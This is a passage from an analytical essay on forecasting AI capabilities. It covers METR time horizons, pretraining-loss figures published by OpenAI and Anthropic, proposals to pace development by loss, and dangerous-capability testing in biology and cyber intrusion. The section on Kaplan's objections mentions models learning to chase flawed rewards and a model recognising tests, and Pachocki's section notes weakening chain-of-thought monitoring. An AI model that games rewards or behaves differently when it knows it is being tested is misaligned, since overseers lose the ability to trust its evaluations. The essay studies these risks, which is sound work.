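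Accelerating curves fit better than a single straight line on three of the four measures, but the best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, with a separate line for reasoning models. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. For example, suppose an index had been rising by 8 points a year, and reasoning models then started 4 points above that trend and gained 20 points a year. After one year, the old trend would be 16 points too low, which is two years of progress at the old rate.

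The finding held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-setting models or all the main releases. The exact growth rate is less certain, since several of the smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI also couldn't separate the effects of the new training from those of the longer answers, because both arrived within a few months of each other.

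This is good evidence that the old trend failed, but nobody could have used the best-fitting curve in advance. A forecaster in August 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to, and would have had to guess that the distinction between reasoning models and earlier ones would matter.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such a restricted setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The same limit applies to METR's later study inside Anthropic, which put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's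 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

If models improved most on checkable tasks, a dangerous speed-up is more likely in computer intrusion than in laboratory biology, because a program can check whether an intrusion worked.

### How METR computes a time horizon

To set a task's length, METR takes the geometric mean of people's successful attempts, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits this curve:

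p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

David Rein, a METR researcher, described some of METR's tasks in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the easiest, which GPT-2 could do, is to pick which of a few files probably contains a password. A middling one is to write 20 or 30 lines of code to process a data file. One of the hardest, at about eight hours, is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words. Rein said METR measures task length because models could already solve Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet often failed at slightly harder versions of booking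 a flight.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, gives a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025 and mentions a possible acceleration in 2024. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists the horizons of later models, which can be used to calculate how fast the record grew between them.

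| Model | Released | Horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

On these figures, o1 arrived roughly on the old seven-month trend, and the change came afterwards, as a faster rate of growth.

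### The same models on a different set of tasks

In early 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also re-tested 14 models, and the growth rate changed.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
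| Since 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

Growth looks faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks, which supports Epoch AI's finding. But growth since 2023 looks faster on the revised set, mainly because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, including a 55% increase in GPT-5's horizon. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The difference between tenfold and 17-fold annual growth is therefore partly due to METR's choice of tasks.

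### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon's doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months if the true figure was 5 hours, and under six weeks if it was 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. That is a fair conclusion about those months, but the measured growth from o1 to GPT-5 doesn't depend on the Opus 4.6 estimate.

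When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. The revised set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

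METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people.

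METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Counting useful designs would have shown no progress, as exact-match scoring did for small models doing arithmetic. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

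### Jumps that depend on the scale

Schaeffer and colleagues' question about metrics also applies to these charts. On a linear axis, the time horizons from GPT-4 to o1 look almost flat, and then the line rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 4 to 40 minutes is as tall as a step from 40 to 400 minutes. The steepness of either chart is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the models.

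A fitted index has a similar problem. For its maths index, Epoch AI assumed that the chance of a right answer is

σ(a · (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a set to 1, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95% each counts as one unit of ability. Those units come from the assumed shape of the curve. A leap from 12% to 88% counts as four units if a is 1, but only one unit if a is 4, so the index can shrink a sudden rise in score to a modest gain. If real questions do not follow the assumed curve, the index can also bend where ability did not.

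The required success rate affects measured progress at least as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR measured a record 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model. Its 80% horizon from the same runs was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

*Research acceleration* uses OpenAI's records of its own staff's work to report how often the company's agents completed research tasks in two length ranges in March and October 2026. Fitting METR's curve to those figures, using the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives rough time horizons.

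| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Two points a month is very little data, and 16 minutes is far outside the lengths in the table. But Naam used OpenAI's more detailed figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and also put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after allowing for badly specified tasks. He calculated that extrapolating from METR's benchmark would give a figure 33 times as long.

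Giving partial credit does not always reveal gradual improvement. In July 2026 METR tried a graded measure, the budget at which spending on an AI agent or a person would yield the same improvement. The agents had to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

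A sudden jump in ability shows up on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, but whether a gradual rise counts as acceleration depends on the units. It is rarely possible to tell a jump from a fast rise from public data, because leading models come out months apart and their margins of error overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives a case where METR's measure may have hidden a real advance. The margins of error for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the later model, was plainly more capable.

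### Witkin, Marcus and the replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work or threaten humanity. He objects that the tasks are tidy and that in the original paper no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. By his count, about a third of the task families from METR's main source have public solutions, which models may have memorised. METR timed only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people in its own professional network, and it paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work.

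Witkin's complaint about pay acknowledges that METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. The small sample is a weakness for any single task. If people's times typically differ by a factor of two, the average of three people's times will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. The original set had 14 tasks of one to four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*, and most of the progress of 2025 fell in that range. Over 14 tasks, independent errors mostly cancel, leaving the overall average off by a factor of about 1.1.

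Bias shared by all the timings does not cancel out. METR (2026) accepts that top engineers would be faster than its contractors, and that different conventions for timing people could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. But if every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The trend is distorted only if the percentage error grows with task length. For example, if measured times rise as the 1.2 power of true times, a measured doubling time of seven months should be 8.4 months. Such an error is most likely in the longest tasks, because METR mostly estimated their lengths.

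Memorised solutions could also distort the trend if newer models had seen more of them. None of this comes close to explaining a 180-fold rise, from 4 minutes to 12 hours, but it could easily explain the difference between two successive models. A commenter on Witkin's article in Transformer replied that the graph clearly contains some signal, so readers should adjust their views somewhat in response. The commenter also asked critics to predict exactly where it would fail to generalise.

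In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the Mythos Preview result in May 2026. He pointed out that 50% success is a low bar, that all the tasks are software tasks, and that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters. He added that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the ECI, which covers more subjects.

Mythos Preview's time horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Naam puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, METR's curve implies horizons of about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. These last two figures are extrapolations, and METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The results for Opus 4.5 and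 from inside OpenAI suggest that growth rates can differ between success rates over short periods.

Rein agreed that the complaint about software was legitimate. He replied that METR is most worried about cyberattacks and automated AI research, which depend on software skills, and that the same training methods might work elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives him some support. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

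### What reasoning models imply for the three claims

The evidence that capabilities rise sharply is modest. Epoch AI found a one-off jump, but it was between the trend lines for two different kinds of model, not a rise from near-chance to high performance. Scaling had already produced a comparable step. GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 had one of 4 minutes, an eightfold increase for what Davidson and colleagues estimated was ten times the training computation.

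Reasoning models support the view that a new model's abilities are hard to predict from older ones, though for a different reason than the one given in 2022. The old trend failed because developers changed the method, which fits the later argument that new techniques can raise performance after pretraining. This failure is not evidence against forecasts for larger models trained in the same way, but it somewhat weakens Shah and colleagues' view that a new training method within the current paradigm was unlikely to produce a jump.

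Reasoning models seem to have caused surprise, but only for a fairly short time. Bengio and colleagues issued an early update to their international report because a yearly report could not keep up with progress. But by March 2025, six months after the preview of o1, METR had noted a possible acceleration, and forecasters could then start fitting a new trend.

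## Company records of pretraining loss set against capability

Benchmark trends show that capabilities improved faster after reasoning models arrived, but they don't show how pretraining loss changed over the same period. Schaeffer and colleagues had explained sudden jumps in measured capability by assuming that loss falls smoothly even when scores jump. For years outsiders could check this only on small or open models, because AI companies kept the losses of their best models secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within two weeks of each other in late 2026.

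The metric explanation can help people foresee a dangerous ability only if a developer can predict loss from scale and then predict abilities from loss. The new figures are relevant to both steps.

### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining and had no further training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed snapshot of company code held out of training.

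If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each loss corresponds to the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the actual next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
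| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot name |

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, made the stronger claim that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where, in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected. Ganguli and colleagues had made the same claim in 2022. Pachocki also expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

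Pachocki's account of the mathematics results comes closest to reporting a sudden jump. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting solutions one after another. But solving an open problem is scored all-or-nothing, so an earlier model that found most of a proof but missed one step would have received no credit. He gives no partial scores for the earlier attempts.

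Small changes in loss also compound over a long answer. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies the probability of a typical 100-token passage by e^15, or more than three million. Most tokens in a company's code are unrelated to proving theorems, so this number is weak evidence about mathematics in particular. Still, a modest fall in average loss is compatible with a very large change in what a model can write. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation may therefore fit the mathematics results quite well, although no one could have used it to predict when they would appear.

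The other levels also call for caution, because Pachocki matched abilities to losses afterwards and some of the matches are loose. For instance, step-by-step prompting had already improved GPT-3's answers, so that ability did not first appear at a loss of 0.91. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of mathematics but questions whether lower loss caused the results, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

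### Whether loss fell smoothly

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's newest internal model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

That model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If loss kept falling from there at the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the earlier rate. When Pachocki's unnamed abilities should arrive therefore depends almost entirely on whether the recent rate lasts.

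Loss fell unevenly even in the slow period. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5, as Mowshowitz points out. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's plot as evidence that pretraining still brings gains. That is right for 2026, but the press reports of a stall that Caputo relied on look reasonable for the two years before.

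The scaling laws relate loss to computation, but OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so a plateau and a bend in its curve do not contradict them. Under the laws, if a developer kept its methods fixed and multiplied its computation by the same factor every year, loss would fall by slightly less each year. A sevenfold speed-up means OpenAI's computation grew faster than before, its methods or data improved, or both.

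Pachocki attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw criticises METR for leaving out a similar and fairly ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using its existing computing power. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

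Anthropic's figures give gw's explanation some support. Kaplan published them on 4 December in reply to Pachocki, and 凤凰网 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. But the numbers for Anthropic's released models show a much smaller change than OpenAI's. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a rate of about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn, a rate of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year. If some general change had made pretraining easier for everyone, the loss of Anthropic's released models should have started falling much faster.

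This comparison has two weak points. There are no figures between February 2025 and April 2026, so the trend could have changed in that gap. The figures for Anthropic's three unreleased models also fell faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year, although three models over three months are weak evidence of a trend.

### Doubts about the measurement

Microsoft provided the only direct comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two numbers are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

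Without a shared tokenizer, loss per token can mislead. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a 1,000-byte file, with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, although neither model predicts the file better. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte instead:

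bits per byte = (number of tokens × loss per token) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.29.

The same problem could affect OpenAI's own curve. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the plot may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text and a higher loss on each. An uncorrected plot would make GPT-4o look worse than it was and could hide some progress after GPT-4. That tokenizer change would not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

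The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but concedes that it is possible and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Since every model is tested on the same text, an unusual sample would shift all the scores together and leave much of the trend intact. A change in training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Pachocki says that loss on code is a poor guide to the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI's newer models learned from a larger share of code, the fall in their loss on code would overstate the improvement in their general ability.

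The company records leave the link from scale to loss largely untested, because neither company published the computation behind each point or a forecast of loss made before training. The records do show that a trend over time is a poor substitute for these data. Extending OpenAI's earlier trend forward from February 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.02 by November, but METR's fit puts the fall at about 0.12. Kaplan says that algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's loss now indicates its abilities much better than the total computation used to train it. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with that view.

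### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's reply contains much better evidence about how loss relates to capability. He paired each model's pretraining loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives some of the pairs that 凤凰网 reports. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company.

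| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
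| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. That is nearly half of the 49 points between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnets gained 10.5 points at the same loss, and Anthropic's internal models gained the same amount between August and November 2026 while loss fell by 0.013.

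Most of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures loss before that stage, so its loss figures cannot reflect the improvement. Pachocki lists this omission among the weaknesses of his measure.

The AECI scores are also imperfect, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. This makes comparisons between the companies unreliable, but it does little to explain differences among OpenAI's own models. Across the whole table, models with much lower losses are also much more capable, so loss orders distant generations correctly, but it often fails to order models that are close together.

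The timing of progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI dated the speed-up in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When the loss started to fall several times faster in 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index did not rise correspondingly faster, according to METR's analysis as reported by 凤凰网. Most of OpenAI's progress seems to have come from reinforcement learning until late 2025, with pretraining contributing a larger share after that, so overall capability could follow a fairly regular trend while the main source of progress changed.

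This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. That formula uses the loss on the task's own answers, which reinforcement learning can reduce directly by making right answers more probable. The companies instead published the average loss of an unfinished model on ordinary text or code. Du and colleagues could relate pretraining loss to test scores with a single curve because they trained all their models on the same mixture of text and tested them without reinforcement learning. Frontier developers have not trained and tested models this way since 2024.

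Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer who wants to argue that a model cannot help build a weapon needs an upper bound. So although a low loss is a good reason to test a model thoroughly, a high loss doesn't justify skipping the tests.

### Proposals to limit development by loss

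Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to keep getting worse as loss falls. He also thinks that as early as 2027, AI could produce so many improvements in pretraining so quickly that safety research could not keep up.

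A loss limit has some advantages. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, while researchers have been able to track loss since before GPT-3. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, but they get a finished model's benchmark scores only after building it. Tenobrus, a METR employee commenting in a personal capacity, thought loss was a better basis for limits than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

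Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, which makes it hard to say how much a given limit would hold back progress. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the 2020 scaling law for model size, which includes no minimum loss, that drop requires about ten times as many parameters. If text had an irreducible loss of 0.5 and the law applied only to the loss above that, the same drop would require about 300 times as many. The exact numbers mean little for modern models, but they show that equal drops in loss could represent very different amounts of progress.

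Kaplan also wants to slow development down, and calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. One of his three objections to using it as a limit is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set just below o3's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Developers could also easily make loss look worse than it is. They could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) declines at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. None of these changes has to hurt the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Kaplan argues that a company could score badly on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying. This argument is convincing for public models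 but much less so for internal ones, which have no customers and are the most likely to speed up AI research.

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flawed reward in any one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he gives automated misalignment ratings for four models that went through later training together. The models with stronger pretraining had lower ratings, which are better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

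Four models from one company are weak support for such a broad conclusion. As Kaplan acknowledges, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good rating. He accepts OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning. He also expects stronger models to make better monitors, and thinks limiting only pretraining carries the greater risk.

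In place of a single limit, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures:

- a capability index for finished models
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research

He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to, and supports a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model for its own capabilities research. Some of this builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computation goes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computation companies use to improve capabilities and count doubtful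 cases as capabilities work. Their limit would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but someone would have to classify everything a company does.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted on 24 November that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing to the limits. Microsoft backed the sharing of data, which is a much smaller commitment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards. A few hours later, according to the same report, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Anthropic's smaller-scale research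 continues during the delay. If Kaplan is right that companies turn to reinforcement learning when they cannot pretrain, a longer delay would need to limit reinforcement learning too.

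## What the dangerous-capability tests recorded from 2023 to 2026

Companies need to know how dangerous their models are before they can agree on when to slow down. Neither pretraining loss nor a general index shows whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. Developers and governments have tested directly for dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research since 2023. The only strong case of a dangerous ability appearing suddenly is in cybersecurity.

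### Biology

The first controlled studies found little benefit from access to a language model. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on questions about creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same month, the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning an attack with a language model produced plans no more workable than those of teams without one. Both studies were small, and OpenAI's trial, which compared groups of about 25 people, could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

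Test results rose over the following year, and in February 2025 OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models getting close to meaningfully helping novices create known threats. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. It had ruled out that earlier models were over the threshold, but could not for Opus 4. In one of its trials, specialists graded plans that people had written for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written without a model scored about 25% on average, those written with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 about 42%, and those written with Opus 4 about 63%.

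In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as "High" risk in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Neither decision followed a jump in ability. A safeguard is either on or off, so the company's response changes in a day even if the evidence has changed slowly, as the graded plans suggest it did. OpenAI had five months between its published warning and its decision. This is probably the best example in the record of dangerous-capability testing working as its first advocates intended.

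The tests were much less useful for showing how large the danger was. In April 2025 researchers led by the non-profit SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on questions about troubleshooting virology lab work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. But a person who gets good written advice may still fail in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without.

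The models made no difference when the trial was scored pass/fail, but the partial measures suggested that they might help. Novices with models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. The pooled estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error ran from 0.74 to 2.6, which includes no benefit, so the trial was too small to confirm one.

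Anthropic now uses two biological thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and kept the ASL-3 protections. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, noted that the decision depended on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May. Anthropic had released new models in June, July and September, and trials with human experts are hard to repeat at that pace.

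### Cybersecurity

Models' skill at computer intrusion is easier to measure than their laboratory skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tracked intrusion skill across several generations of models. AISI reports that leading models completed apprentice-level tasks about 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by late 2025.

The institute built a harder test, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models on it. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. None of the seven completed all 32 steps, so a pass/fail score would have stayed at zero over those 18 months while the average number of steps completed rose almost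 sixfold.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic later wrote that models of this class "present significant risks". The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The first three rows come from Anthropic's tests and the last two from AISI's.

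| Test | What the score counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in the Firefox browser | Working attacks, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs | Results at the highest of five levels of severity | 0 | 10 |
| Open-source programs | Results at the two lowest levels | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| AISI's simulated network | Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
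| AISI's simulated network | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The rows that count only complete success rise from zero or near zero to serious levels, while partial measures of the same tests roughly double or rise by about a third. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore applies to dangerous abilities as well as to arithmetic, and people who saw only the headline results had reason to think the change was more abrupt than it was.

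Their argument doesn't explain away the jump, though. At the smaller token budget, the average on AISI's network had been rising by about 0.45 steps a month. Even if a larger budget raised every model's score by 60%, the rate would be only about 0.7 steps a month, whereas the average rose by 3 a month between February and April. This comparison is rough because the steps differ in difficulty and ten attempts is a small sample, but the partial score was also well above its trend.

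In the metric critique's formula, the logarithm of the success rate is proportional to the loss on the task. Applied to the Firefox result, the formula implies that the loss fell by a factor of between 5 and 15 in two months, if each model had between 250 and 500 attempts. GPT-3's improvement on three-digit sums required an 11-fold fall in loss, over a 13-fold increase in model size. All-or-nothing scoring explains why earlier progress hardly showed, but not why the underlying improvement was so fast.

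The evidence that Mythos Preview was off trend in general ability is more mixed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds from Anthropic's own index scores that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Marcus had pointed out that the model was close to the trend on the public version of the index. Both findings can be right if the model improved most on skills such as programming, which matter more for intrusion than for a broad average.

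Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview for these attacks, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In July, it gave the same explanation for Opus 5's cyber skills. The first policy papers had warned that developers could produce dangerous abilities without trying to, and although they had to argue this by analogy in 2023, they could now cite a direct example.

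Testing revealed the ability before release, and Anthropic changed its plans because of the results, but testing gave much less warning before training. Opus 4.6's two successes were an early sign, but such successes were so rare that the ten tries in Anthropic's 2023 policy would probably have missed them. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's simulated network, so a rule that covered only the first company to notice would have protected people very briefly.

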